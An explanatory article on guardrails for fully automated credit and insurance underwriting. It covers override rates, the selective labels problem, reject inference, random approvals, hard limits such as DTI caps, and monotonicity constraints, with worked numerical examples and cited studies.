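# Guardrails for automated lending and insurance underwriting without human override

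## How automated lending and insurance decisions are made, and what an override is

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. Bank officers and insurance clerks once did nearly all of it by reading the file and forming a view. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, dates the first statistical scoring models to more than fifty years before its publication. Many lenders and insurers now let a model accept, refuse or price an application in seconds, and in some of these systems no one can overrule the model. In the strict sense, a decision is fully automated if no person reviews it or can reverse it before it takes effect.

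Firms automate for speed, cost and consistency. The OCC observed in its 2021 "Retail Lending" booklet that many bank managers prefer to automate as many application decisions as possible because it is cheaper and more efficient. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued for consistency in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of short essays on mortgage scoring. Underwriters will disagree about whether a spotless year makes up for three 60-day delinquencies two years ago, whereas a model fitted to hundreds of thousands of past loans makes the same trade-off for every applicant. However, if the model weighs something wrongly, it does so for every applicant too.

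### From application to notice

Suppose someone applies online for an unsecured personal loan. The lender first asks for the applicant's income, housing and employment details, and gets their history of past debts from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing). It also checks the applicant's identity and looks for signs of fraud.

Mistakes at this point carry through to the end. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, describes one in its chapter *Scoring and Modeling*. Some card issuers have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and a scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance instead. Suppose a person owes $1,800 on a card with a $10,000 limit and has never owed more than $2,000 on it. If the model treats $2,000 as the limit, it calculates that the person is using 90% of their credit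 rather than 18%, and the score drops.

The lender also applies policy rules, which its managers set in advance and which can run before or after the scoring. For example, a bank's system may count a bankruptcy on the credit report against the applicant separately from the score, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024, in a chapter dated March 2007). Another common rule sets a maximum ratio of debt to income.

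Then the model scores the application. To build a traditional scorecard, developers take a sample of old accounts, sort them into good and bad (an ordinary credit card account 90 days late would usually be bad), and look for the answers and credit-report entries that separate the two groups. Each answer earns points, which add up to the score. According to the FDIC, the sample usually includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants. The developers have to guess whether the refused applicants would have repaid. A machine-learning model replaces the table of points with a more complicated function, but the lender can use its score in the same way.

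A score primarily ranks applicants by how risky they appear. To turn scores into odds, the lender must compare them with actual repayment. On an illustrative OCC curve, a score of 200 corresponded to 60 good accounts for every bad one. If conditions worsen, the same score might correspond to only 30, even though the ranking of applicants has not changed.

The lender turns a ranking into decisions by setting a cut-off score and refusing applications that score below it. The cut-off is a business judgement. A lower one brings in more customers and more losses, so managers choose the balance they want, sometimes with a different cut-off for each group of customers. Some lenders add a referral band, a range of scores around the cut-off in which applications go to a person. In the OCC's example, the band ran from 190 to 210.

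An application can have four results, which the OCC calls auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The two "recommended" results generally go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, while loans secured on a house or a car usually get some manual review because someone has to consider what the collateral is worth. The lender then notifies the applicant, who may well be the first person to learn of a fully automated refusal. The OCC expects a bank's procedures to cover this notice and any disclosures the law requires.

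### The debt-to-income ratio

Many fixed rules depend on the debt-to-income ratio (DTI). *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, a guide for borrowers from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines it as all monthly debt payments divided by gross (pre-tax) monthly income. In its example, a borrower pays $1,500 a month on a mortgage, $100 on a car loan and $400 on other debts, for a total of $2,000. On a gross income of $5,000 a month, the DTI is 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 40%.

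A borrower's DTI depends on how the bank measures debt. Credit reports do not always show the monthly payment on a debt, so most banks estimate it, for instance at 1.5% to 2.5% of the balance, according to the OCC. If the same borrower had another $10,000 of card debt, a 1.5% estimate would add $150 a month and raise the DTI to 43%, while a 2.5% estimate would add $250 and raise it to 45%. The borrower would pass a bank's 44% ceiling only under the lower estimate. The OCC's booklet also defines debt-to-income in two ways. Its glossary compares monthly payments with monthly income, but its list of ways to measure a borrower's capacity divides total outstanding debt by annual income.

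### How a life insurance application differs

A life insurer assesses an application by estimating how likely the applicant is to die while the policy runs. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* gives three possible outcomes: acceptance, rejection, or a loading, which is an extra charge for extra risk. Insurers have traditionally made this decision by sorting people into risk classes whose members have similar characteristics and pay similar premiums. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) describes a shift away from such classes towards extensive use of data about the individual.

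Life insurers also use different evidence from lenders. A lender can buy a credit report cheaply, but blood tests and medical examinations cost more and put applicants off. According to *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022), machine learning is attractive partly because easily collected data can sometimes predict well enough to spare applicants more intrusive questions. Medical examinations were already rare at one medium-sized Taiwanese company, which sold 629,331 life policies between 1998 and 2013. It required no physical examination for more than 96% of the people it insured, although about 20% had riskier jobs that called for extra underwriting, according to *Applying economic measures to lapse risk management with machine learning approaches* (2019). These figures come from a single firm that sold mostly through its own agents, and a person may still have reviewed the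 applications.

The largest difference between lending and insurance decisions is how long it takes to learn whether they were right. The OCC estimates that whether a borrower was a good risk normally becomes apparent within 18 to 24 months of the loan. A life insurer that puts a healthy 35-year-old in the wrong class may not find out for decades, and may never find out if the customer stops paying premiums and the policy lapses.

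### Overrides and the reasons for them

An override is a person's reversal of the decision the model's score would have produced. Refusing an applicant who scored above the cut-off is a high-side override, and approving one who scored below it is a low-side override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines both in terms of accepted and rejected risks, so its definitions also cover insurance. An insurance underwriter might also keep the acceptance but remove the loading, which is the extra premium charged for higher risk.

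The OCC's 1997 bulletin sorted overrides by the reason for them. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application. An informational override is based on information that was unavailable to the model or too rare for it to be trained on, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. Longhofer's example is a run of missed payments that the applicant can trace to a documented illness that has since been cured, a circumstance no scorecard records. An intuitive override is based on what the OCC called "gut feeling".

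Intuition is the hardest of these to defend, because a reviewer can check a bank balance or a doctor's letter but has little way to check a hunch. It also allows prejudice back into the decision. Dan Immergluck of Grand Valley State University, writing in the same collection as Longhofer, cited the Deposit Guaranty case, in which the lender was found to have favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. The OCC therefore wanted banks to record every override by reason and track how the resulting loans performed, which also helped them assess the model.

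Longhofer disliked the word "override". On this account, mortgage lenders use objective standards to sort applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and an underwriter decides the Maybes. The score only identifies the cases that need human judgement, so an underwriter who decides one of them has not overridden anything. That seems right for the mortgage lending Longhofer had in mind, but it depends on a person reviewing the Maybes. Once software turns each Maybe into a yes or a no, the score becomes the decision, and the only remaining question is whether anyone can reverse it.

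### Counting overrides

Software vendors measured override rates in different ways, so in 1997 the OCC recommended two formulas:

High-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants who scored above it

Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants who scored below it

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 6,000 score above the cut-off and 4,000 score below it. Staff refuse 300 of those above the cut-off and approve 120 of those below it.

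| | Approved | Refused | Total | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 | 300 ÷ 6,000 = 5% |
| Below the cut-off | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 | 120 ÷ 4,000 = 3% |
| All applicants | 5,820 | 4,180 | 10,000 | 420 ÷ 10,000 = 4.2% |

Two banks with the same override practices may report different override rates because they use different denominators. The 120 low-side approvals are 3% of the applicants who scored too low, 1.2% of all applicants, and about 2.1% of approved loans.

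Referral bands can also hide overrides. Some banks left applications in the band out of their override counts, reasoning that these had no automatic decision to reverse. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the cut-off when counting overrides. Suppose the band runs from 190 to 210, the cut-off in the table, and contains 800 of the 4,000 low scorers, including 100 of the 120 who were approved. Leaving out the band gives a low-side override rate of 20 ÷ 3,200, or about 0.6%. The OCC's method gives 120 ÷ 4,000, or 3%.

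The formulas count outcomes without distinguishing those produced by people from those produced by programs, which matters for systems that run without people. If a program refuses 300 high scorers because a fixed rule bars anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the high-side "override rate" is 5% even though no person reviewed the files. Anyone who wants to know how much human judgement remains in a system has to separate those refusals from the ones staff made.

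The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 guidance on April 17, 2026. Both formulas from the 1997 guidance also appear in the FDIC's credit card manual. The glossary of the OCC's retail lending booklet includes only the high-side formula, which counts applicants exactly at the cut-off as above it.

Neither the OCC nor the FDIC ever named a correct override rate. The OCC thought it depended on the product, whether the model advised a person or made the decision, and how far the bank had moved from human to automated underwriting. Both regulators worried about too many overrides, and the FDIC considered a high volume equivalent to having no cut-off score.

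### Degrees of automation

The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) divides underwriting processes into automated, manual and hybrid. For overrides, a more useful distinction is a person's role in relation to the model's output.

In some firms, the model only recommends a decision, and an underwriter must approve it before it takes effect. The underwriter could in principle override any recommendation, but in practice this depends on how much time they have and how welcome disagreement is. Other firms use a referral band, where people decide the applications near the cut-off and software decides the rest. An applicant far below the band gets a fully automated refusal even though the lender employs underwriters, so calling a whole firm "automated" or "human" can be misleading. In a system with no override, the score and fixed rules decide every application.

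Fifth Third Bank had a committee review each week every mortgage it had denied to a minority applicant, according to its vice president Chris Aldridge in the San Francisco Fed's collection. If such a review happens before the refusal takes effect, the decision is not fully automated. If it happens afterwards, it is closer to an appeal. In both cases the review can only produce low-side overrides, because it does not cover approvals.

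When no person can override the model, the firm has to rely on guardrails, which are controls outside the model that limit, check or stop its decisions. A hard limit is a fixed rule that applies whatever the score, such as refusing every applicant whose DTI is above 45%. An audit is a review of decisions, rules and records by people who did not build or run the system. Re-testing, also called revalidation, checks a model in use against new data, either on a schedule or after some trigger. The OCC considered regular validation "particularly critical" for a bank that bases its decisions on the model alone.

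## What a lender stops learning when nobody can override the model

To validate a model, a lender compares its predictions with how borrowers repaid, which is possible only for people who got loans. If every decision follows the score, all of those people scored above the cut-off, and the lender can't check the model's predictions for anyone below it. Staff overrides used to provide some repayment data for that group. In the example of 10,000 applicants, staff approved 120 of the 4,000 people who scored below the cut-off, and the lender eventually learned whether those 120 repaid.

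### What overrides reveal

When an underwriter approves someone the model would have refused (a low-side override), the lender learns whether that person repays. *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company FICO, gives a rule of thumb that these loans should perform no worse than loans to people who scored just above the cut-off. Suppose a lender makes 120 override loans, and 8% of borrowers just above the cut-off default. If 6 of the override loans default (5%), the underwriters have probably noticed something that the model doesn't capture. If 24 default (20%), the model's lower ranking of these applicants was correct, and the override policy needs review.

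A high-side override produces no repayment record, because the applicant never gets the loan, but the lender can learn from the underwriter's written reason for refusing. If 90 of the 300 high scorers whom staff refused had a court judgment against them, and the model has no data on court judgments, its developers could consider adding judgments as a variable. In 1997, the OCC told banks to set maximum override rates and watch the levels closely, to find out whether their models were "missing factors identified as important determinants of behavior".

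The underwriters may be wrong about court judgments, but nobody can check because they refused all 90 people. Where there are many such refusals, FICO suggests approving a small portion of them and tracking how they perform. FICO also says a rising override rate may mean that underwriters have lost confidence in the model and that it needs rebuilding. A lender that allows no overrides doesn't get this warning, because its override rate stays at zero however bad the model becomes.

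### The selective labels problem

The underlying difficulty is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases them.

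Let X be everything the lender has recorded about an applicant. Let D = 1 if the lender approves the loan, and Y = 1 if the borrower defaults. The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with characteristics X would default. Its loan records can show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that an approved applicant with those characteristics defaults.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for rejected applicants' missing outcomes need two conditions. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics X, approval (D = 1) must be unrelated to whether they would default. Every applicant must also have had some chance of approval, so P(D = 1 | X) must be above zero. If both conditions hold, the lender can weight each loan by one over its chance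 of approval, so that a borrower who had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten applicants.

A strict cut-off satisfies the first condition because the decision depends only on X. It fails the second because applicants below the cut-off had no chance of approval, and weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the data. A model fitted to approved loans will still produce a default probability for these applicants, but only by extrapolating from applicants who were approved.

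Overrides give some low scorers a chance of approval, but underwriters may choose them for reasons missing from the model's input data, X, such as a documented illness. For this reason, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) lists overrides among the causes of data "missing not at random", the hardest kind of missing data to correct for.

Without assumptions, the lender can say very little about the people it refused. Suppose 24 of the 120 override loans default. Of the 4,000 low scorers, at least 24 would have defaulted and at most 24 + 3,880 = 3,904, so the default rate is between 0.6% and 97.6%. That is only slightly narrower than the 0% to 100% range without overrides. The overrides become useful once the lender assumes that the 120 resemble at least some of the other 3,880.

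Real data can leave the default rate among all applicants almost as uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012, LendingClub refused 337,277 applications and made 53,367 loans that had since either defaulted or been fully repaid. Of those loans, 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could therefore have been anything from 2.2%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 88.6%, if all of them would have.

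A lender's tests of its own model can be badly wrong because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people hope to improve. Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the effect because Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo had usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two groups came from similar applicants, about 73% to 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad, and the other 16% to 27% would have been repaid.

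The same researchers also simulated a lender, which let them see every outcome. When they tested the model on past approvals, about 1.4% of the loans it would accept appeared to be bad. When they tested it on new applicants from the whole population, about 21% of the loans it would accept were bad. The gap's size depends on the simulated population, which was much riskier than an ordinary bank's customers, but the researchers found a gap in the same direction at Monedo.

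### Retraining on the model's own approvals

Retraining a model on new loans can correct some kinds of mistakes but not others. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted default rate is above 12%, and its model predicts 20% for people who have recently changed jobs when their actual rate is 6%. The lender refuses all of them. A year later it retrains the model on its new loans, none of which went to recent job-changers, so the new data contain no evidence that the 20% is wrong.

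In the reverse case, the model predicts a 6% default rate and the true rate is 20%. The lender approves these applicants, loses money on them and has the evidence to correct the model at the next retraining. A lender can therefore usually use its own records to correct a model that is too lenient, but not one that is too strict. Even a few low-side overrides could have exposed the first mistake, if they had happened to include some job-changers.

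*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop that arises when the data for retraining depend on the model's decisions, but not when every applicant's outcome enters the data regardless of the decision. It also describes a second loop, through the applicant's credit record. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, but a refused applicant doesn't get that chance. A mistaken refusal may therefore affect the applicant's next application as well as the next model.

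Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated the retraining loop with three sets of real loan data, from Taiwan, China and the United States. The simulated bank trained its first model on a random sample of borrowers. In each later round, the model screened new applicants, and the bank added only the approved ones to its data and retrained. For comparison, Scarone and Baeza-Yates trained an "oracle" model on everyone drawn, including the people the bank had refused.

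The bank's accuracy, the share of its predictions that were correct, slipped in nearly every case. Its recall, the share of good payers whom the model identified as good, rose markedly, but only because good payers whom the model refused never entered the bank's data and so made up less and less of its records. An outside observer with only those records would see recall improving and precision (the share of approved borrowers who repaid) steady or slightly up, and could attribute the lower accuracy to a change in the market.

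The simulation may misstate the size of these effects. It included nobody whom the original lenders had refused, because default records exist only for people who got credit. The simulated bank also started with thousands of random loans, which few real banks have. In a separate simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model did improve gradually over 500 rounds of retraining, because it had more data. However, the loans it accepted still had a bad rate about 6 percentage points higher, on average, than those accepted by a model trained on every outcome. Retraining can therefore improve a model and still leave a loss that the lender cannot detect.

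### Why reject inference cannot supply the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a default. Another scores them with a model built from approved loans and labels each one good or bad by score. A third, parcelling, sorts them into score bands and assumes a share of bad loans in each, usually higher than among approved borrowers with similar scores. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) also mentions reweighting, which gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused applicants.

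Newer methods are more selective about which refused applicants they label. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025), for example, combines a search for outliers with a rule for selecting confident predictions. This avoids some wild guesses, but the labels are still predictions, not observed outcomes. If the model overestimates the risk of lending to people who recently changed jobs, it will label many of the refused ones as defaulters, and the next model will be trained on those labels as if they were real loan outcomes.

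*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used a model trained on approved applicants to score 264 refused ones. The model rated none of them low-risk. The paper concludes that the refusals were grounded in genuine risk and that the result strengthens confidence in extending the model to new applicants. But the test can show only that the model's scores match the earlier decisions, and they would also match if both were wrong about the same people.

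De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose using human judgement where outcome data are missing. If experts almost always turn down a certain kind of case, the researchers would treat that decision as the outcome, on the assumption that experts are usually right when they agree. That may be reasonable for lenders with experienced underwriters. A lender with no underwriters has no expert decisions to use, only the model's own refusals.

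More sophisticated statistics can correct for a lender's selection of applicants, but they need a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts default but has no separate influence on approval, and lenders may not have one. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 and seen 169 of them default. An earlier study, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the applicant's current address as the shadow variable because it made almost no difference to approval. It also made almost no difference to default, scoring 0.33 on a test where Bücker's standard for a useful variable was 10.

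None of the bank's 13 characteristics predicted default without also influencing approval. Only the credit bureau score passed the test for predicting default, and it was among the strongest influences on approval. Bücker then looked at 1,839,397 LendingClub applications from 2014 and found no such characteristic among the six available. A competent lender already uses whatever predicts default, so a characteristic that predicts default will normally have influenced approval too. Bücker concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct.

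*Reject Inference* (2025) reports that specialists disagree about whether the benefits of reject inference are due to chance or amount to a moderate improvement. The Monedo data support the second view, but only for some methods. When the model approved the 20% to 40% of applicants it rated safest, 23.9% of loans went bad if the developers ignored refused applicants, and 22.1% if they used the best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues had designed themselves. Labelling every refused applicant as bad raised the figure to 31.4%. Only four of the nine methods ranked better overall than ignoring refused applicants.

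The researchers could rank the methods only because they had the random approvals. A lender without random approvals would have to choose a method by testing it on past approvals, which Kozodoi and colleagues found misleading. The choice could matter a great deal over repeated retraining. Bücker cites a 2026 paper by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference raised accuracy while recall collapsed.

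A lender can sometimes buy credit bureau records showing how the people it refused repaid other lenders. These outcomes are real rather than inferred, but they exist only for applicants whom another lender approved, and they describe a different loan on different terms.

### The case against relying on overrides

People approved through overrides are also a poor sample of everyone below the cut-off. Suppose all 120 people whom staff approved had large deposits at the bank, and only 12 defaulted. A lender that applied this 10% rate to all 4,000 low scorers would expect 400 defaults. If the true rate for the group is 20%, there would be 800. Another thousand overrides of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

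High-side overrides also distort the default rate that the lender observes above the cut-off. Suppose 360 of the 6,000 people who scored above it, or 6%, would default. Staff refuse 300 of the 6,000, including 60 of the future defaulters. The lender then sees 300 defaults among 5,700 loans, or 5.3%, and the score looks slightly better than it is. If staff instead refused 3,000 people, including 240 of the future defaulters, the lender would see a default rate of 4% and could not tell how much of that low rate was due to the score.

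The FDIC told examiners that a high volume of overrides jeopardises management's ability to measure whether the scoring system works, and that human judgement added to a model can seriously compromise later validation. The OCC was concerned that too many overrides would negate the use of the model. Neither warning is a reason to avoid a small number of well-documented overrides.

Overrides also create a risk of discrimination, and the OCC told its examiners to focus particularly on them when looking for unequal treatment. Examiners might compare rejected applicants from a legally protected group with other applicants who had similar scores but got loans through an override. The OCC reasoned that if the score alone decides, two people with different scores are not in similar positions, so there is no unequal treatment of this kind between them. A model can still disadvantage a group through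 the variables it uses. But biased overrides also damage the lender's data, because a lender that learns mainly from the low scorers its staff liked will know least about the rest.

Human decisions are most useful as evidence when underwriters differ. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that one decision-maker may approve a person whom another would refuse. If files are assigned to underwriters at random, the lenient underwriters' loans show how some of the applications refused by strict underwriters would have turned out. This comes close to an experiment, although it reveals nothing about applicants whom every underwriter would refuse. A single model with one cut-off removes this variation, so a lender that wants it must create it deliberately.

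### Approving a few refusals at random

The direct way to get this repayment data is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse. In the running example, with no overrides, a 1% share of the 4,000 low scorers is 40 loans. Every low scorer had the same one-in-a-hundred chance of approval, so the lender gives each loan a weight of 100. If 8 of the 40 borrowers default, the lender estimates that 800 of the 4,000, or 20%, would have defaulted. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the test costs $40,000, before counting interest from the 32 borrowers who repaid.

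Forty loans give only a rough estimate of the default rate. The table shows the approximate range of true default rates consistent with a 20% default rate in samples of different sizes (a 95% confidence interval).

| Share of low scorers approved | Loans | Defaults | Cost of defaults | Plausible default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 8 | $40,000 | 10% to 35% |
| 4% | 160 | 32 | $160,000 | 15% to 27% |
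| 10% | 400 | 80 | $400,000 | 16% to 24% |

The smallest test would be enough to show that a model predicting a 60% default rate below the cut-off was far too strict. It could not establish whether the actual rate was 15% or 25%, and it would provide almost no information about any particular group. If 400 of the 4,000 applicants were self-employed, the sample would include about four of them.

A lender can also give some low scorers a higher chance of approval than others, as long as it records each chance. Suppose 1,000 of the low scorers were just below the cut-off. The lender might approve 3% of these and one in 300 of the remaining 3,000, which again makes 40 loans, 30 near the cut-off and 10 further down. It would then weight each loan in the first group by about 33 and each loan in the second by 300. It would learn more about the applicants whom a small change in the cut-off would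 affect, but its estimate for the rest would be less reliable.

Compliance Action's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* (2005) reported that some high-volume creditors had experimented with approving every applicant for a brief period, with cautiously low credit limits for those they would normally refuse. Low limits keep the cost down, but they also change what the lender learns, since someone who can repay $300 may not be able to repay $5,000. The FDIC considered it too expensive and potentially detrimental to improve a model by lending to people who would otherwise be refused. Borrowers who default on these experimental loans also damage their credit records.

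The expense depends heavily on the product. If each default cost $60,000, as it might on a mortgage, the lender would lose $480,000 on the same 40 loans rather than $40,000. Random approval is therefore most practical for small unsecured loans like Monedo's.

If a lender can afford them, random approvals are better than overrides for estimating how the whole refused group would have repaid, and for checking whether the model or the cut-off is too strict. The lender knows each applicant's chance of approval, and nobody's preferences affect who gets in. But random approvals are much worse than overrides at finding rare exceptions. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 low scorers had missed payments because of a documented illness from which they have since recovered. A 1% random sample would have about an 82% chance of including none of them. An underwriter reading the files might find all 20, and would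 also write down what they had in common.

### The wait for results

Overrides and random approvals both produce repayment data slowly, because loan quality normally takes 18 to 24 months to show. A lender making 500 loans a day will have made about 270,000 in 18 months, or 360,000 in 24, before it can properly judge the first day's loans. If a mistake in the model adds one percentage point to the default rate, the 270,000 loans will include 2,700 extra defaults, which at $5,000 each would cost $13.5 million.

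Some warnings come sooner, such as missed payments in the first few months, though these are only a partial guide. The OCC also recommended "front-end" reports, which compare applicants' scores with those the developers expected. A bank can produce these reports soon after launching a model. The FDIC suggested benchmarking the model against another source of predictions. But a change in the applicants does not prove that the scores are wrong, and when two models disagree, either could be wrong.

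When an underwriter overrides the model, the lender can read the written reason the same day. For example, if a score is low because a card issuer failed to report a credit limit, an underwriter with the applicant's card statement can see the error at once. If the same reason appears on thirty files in a week, the lender knows to check its data. Repayment records would reveal the problem slowly and indirectly, and if the error leads to refusals, a fully automated lender will have no repayment records for those applicants.

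Someone has to read the files to find such errors, but that person doesn't necessarily need the power to reverse decisions. A lender could have underwriters review a random sample of refusals and record what they would have decided and why. The lender would then keep the early warnings, provided the reviewers took as much care as they would if their verdicts could change the outcome. It would still have no repayment records for the people it refused.

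## What a hard limit can and cannot guarantee

Even if nobody can override a model, a hard limit can stop some of its outputs from taking effect. For a lender with a cut-off score and a maximum DTI, the combined rule is:

Approve only if the score ≥ the cut-off, and DTI ≤ the limit, and the application passes every other rule.

If the limit on debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is 43%, the system refuses an applicant who pays $2,300 a month on debts out of an income of $5,000, because 2,300 ÷ 5,000 is 46%. It refuses even if the model gives this applicant the highest possible score, since failing one condition is enough. The lender can therefore be sure, without examining the model, that no approved loan has a recorded DTI above 43%, even if a faulty update replaces the scores with random numbers.

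A hard limit can only remove approvals, so it protects the lender from a model that is too lenient but doesn't help good applicants whom the model scores too low. It also adds to the selective labels problem, because the lender can't tell from its own data whether 43% was the right limit.

### Why the limit sits outside the model

Many credit models use debt-to-income ratio (DTI) as an input, but this does not guarantee that approved borrowers' DTIs will stay below any particular level. On a scorecard, a DTI of 60% might subtract 40 points, while ten years in the same job adds 25 and a clean repayment record adds 30, so the applicant's strengths outweigh the debt. Scores are designed to make such trade-offs, which can change whenever the lender retrains the model. A DTI limit in separate code stays the same until someone edits it, and an auditor can check it by searching the loan records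 for breaches.

Language models give lenders another reason to keep limits separate from the model that makes the decision. A bank can write its policy in ordinary English and instruct a model to follow it, but the same model then interprets the policy and decides whether it has complied. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) reports a test of this arrangement at Santander's AI lab on 300 synthetic banking cases. With only the written policy, Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, chose the correct outcome from five options in 42% of cases. Accuracy rose to 91% after the researchers added controls in ordinary code, including gates that declined any case with both a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7.

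That gain probably overstates the benefit of the gates. They decided only 33% of the cases, so other controls must have contributed, such as having a program rather than the model list the options. The correct answers also came from rules that used the same risk score as the gates. A stronger language model might narrow the gap. But the guarantee for the cases the gates decide doesn't depend on how good the model is.

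An insurance prototype shows how a model can fail to apply a simple rule. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) wrote ten underwriting rules for commercial insurance and put the six strictest, called hard stops, into fixed code. One test application came from a courier firm whose main driver had a drink-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident within three years. A single language model given the whole application missed the violations, which appeared in a free-text history, and quoted a premium of $5,200. The application was stopped by the coded rule against drivers with two or more major violations.

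Singh and Bhowmick tested a prototype with coded rules against a single model on 20 synthetic applications, six of which called for a hard stop. The prototype's rules caught all six, and the single model caught five. But the single model decided 15 of the 20 correctly overall and the prototype 14, because the prototype left softer judgements to a smaller, weaker model. Fixed code is reliable on questions that someone has already reduced to a number and a threshold, but much of underwriting involves other kinds of questions.

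### Limits on applicants, loans and the portfolio

Limits on the applicant include a maximum debt-to-income ratio (DTI) and a minimum age. Limits on the loan include a maximum amount and a maximum loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the property securing it. A $180,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house has a loan-to-value ratio of 90%. Lenders use DTI to judge whether the borrower can keep paying, and loan-to-value to judge how much they could recover if the borrower stops. Singh and Bhowmick's insurance rules include similar limits, such as stops for fleets of more than 20 vehicles and for properties insured for more than $10 million.

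Limits on individual loans do not cap the total amount lent. A lender that makes 400 loans a day, averaging $15,000, lends $6 million a day and $180 million in 30 days. If a fault in its income data doubled approvals to 800 a day, it would lend $360 million in 30 days, even with every loan under a $25,000 cap. A daily volume limit of $6.5 million would hold the 30-day total to $195 million, whatever the model approved. On busy days, though, the system would turn away or delay good applicants who applied late.

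A lender might also limit the share of risky loans, for example by allowing no more than 10% of lending to go to borrowers with a debt-to-income ratio above 36%. That permits $18 million of riskier loans on $180 million of lending, but $36 million if total lending doubles, so the lender also needs a limit on volume.

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes a similar pairing for insurance. The underwriting program chooses policies to maximise expected profit, subject to two constraints. The expected loss on any one risk must not exceed a set threshold, and the sum of the accepted policies' "value at risk" must not exceed the insurer's capital limit. A policy's value at risk is the amount its losses will not exceed with some high probability, such as 99.5%.

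A hard limit on total value at risk can miss rare, large claims if the total is the sum of the figures for single policies. For example, a policy with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim has a 99.8% chance of no claim, so its value at risk at the 99.5% level is zero. An insurer could accept 10,000 such policies and the sum would still be zero, although the insurer should expect about 20 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. To limit its exposure to these claims, the insurer has to calculate the value at risk of the whole portfolio.

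### Limits on the model's shape

A monotonicity constraint limits how the model itself can behave. If an applicant's debt-to-income ratio (DTI) rises and every other input stays the same, the predicted risk cannot fall. Without the constraint, a flexible model can learn from past approvals that a higher DTI means lower risk. For example, underwriters may have approved people with a DTI of 55% only if they had large savings. If those borrowers repaid better than borrowers at 45%, a model with no data on savings would give the higher DTI a better score.

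The constraint lowers accuracy, though often by very little. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets, using three programs that build models from many small decision trees. These programs enforce the constraint by restricting how each tree can split the data and what it can predict. Koklev mainly measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

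AUC fell by an average of 0.1% with more than 800,000 LendingClub training loans and constraints on three of the eight inputs. It fell by 2.4% with 7,352 Polish company records and constraints on 41 of the 64 inputs. The Polish models' Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, also got 12.9% worse. That would matter most to a lender that uses those probabilities to set interest rates.

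A monotone model can still approve someone with a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 90% if their other characteristics are good enough, so a monotonicity constraint doesn't replace a DTI limit. The constraint also holds only when the other inputs stay the same. Someone who takes out a loan to pay off three credit cards changes several inputs at once, and the score could move either way. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) adds that the constraint does not guarantee fairness. It fixes the direction of each input's effect, but the model can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

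### Referring unfamiliar cases

Lenders can also withhold automated decisions from applicants unlike those in the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, in which a model abstains where mistakes are more likely. A referral band is a simple form of ambiguity rejection and can miss an unfamiliar applicant. For example, a seasonal worker paid in a foreign currency might score far above the cut-off even though the training data included nobody similar.

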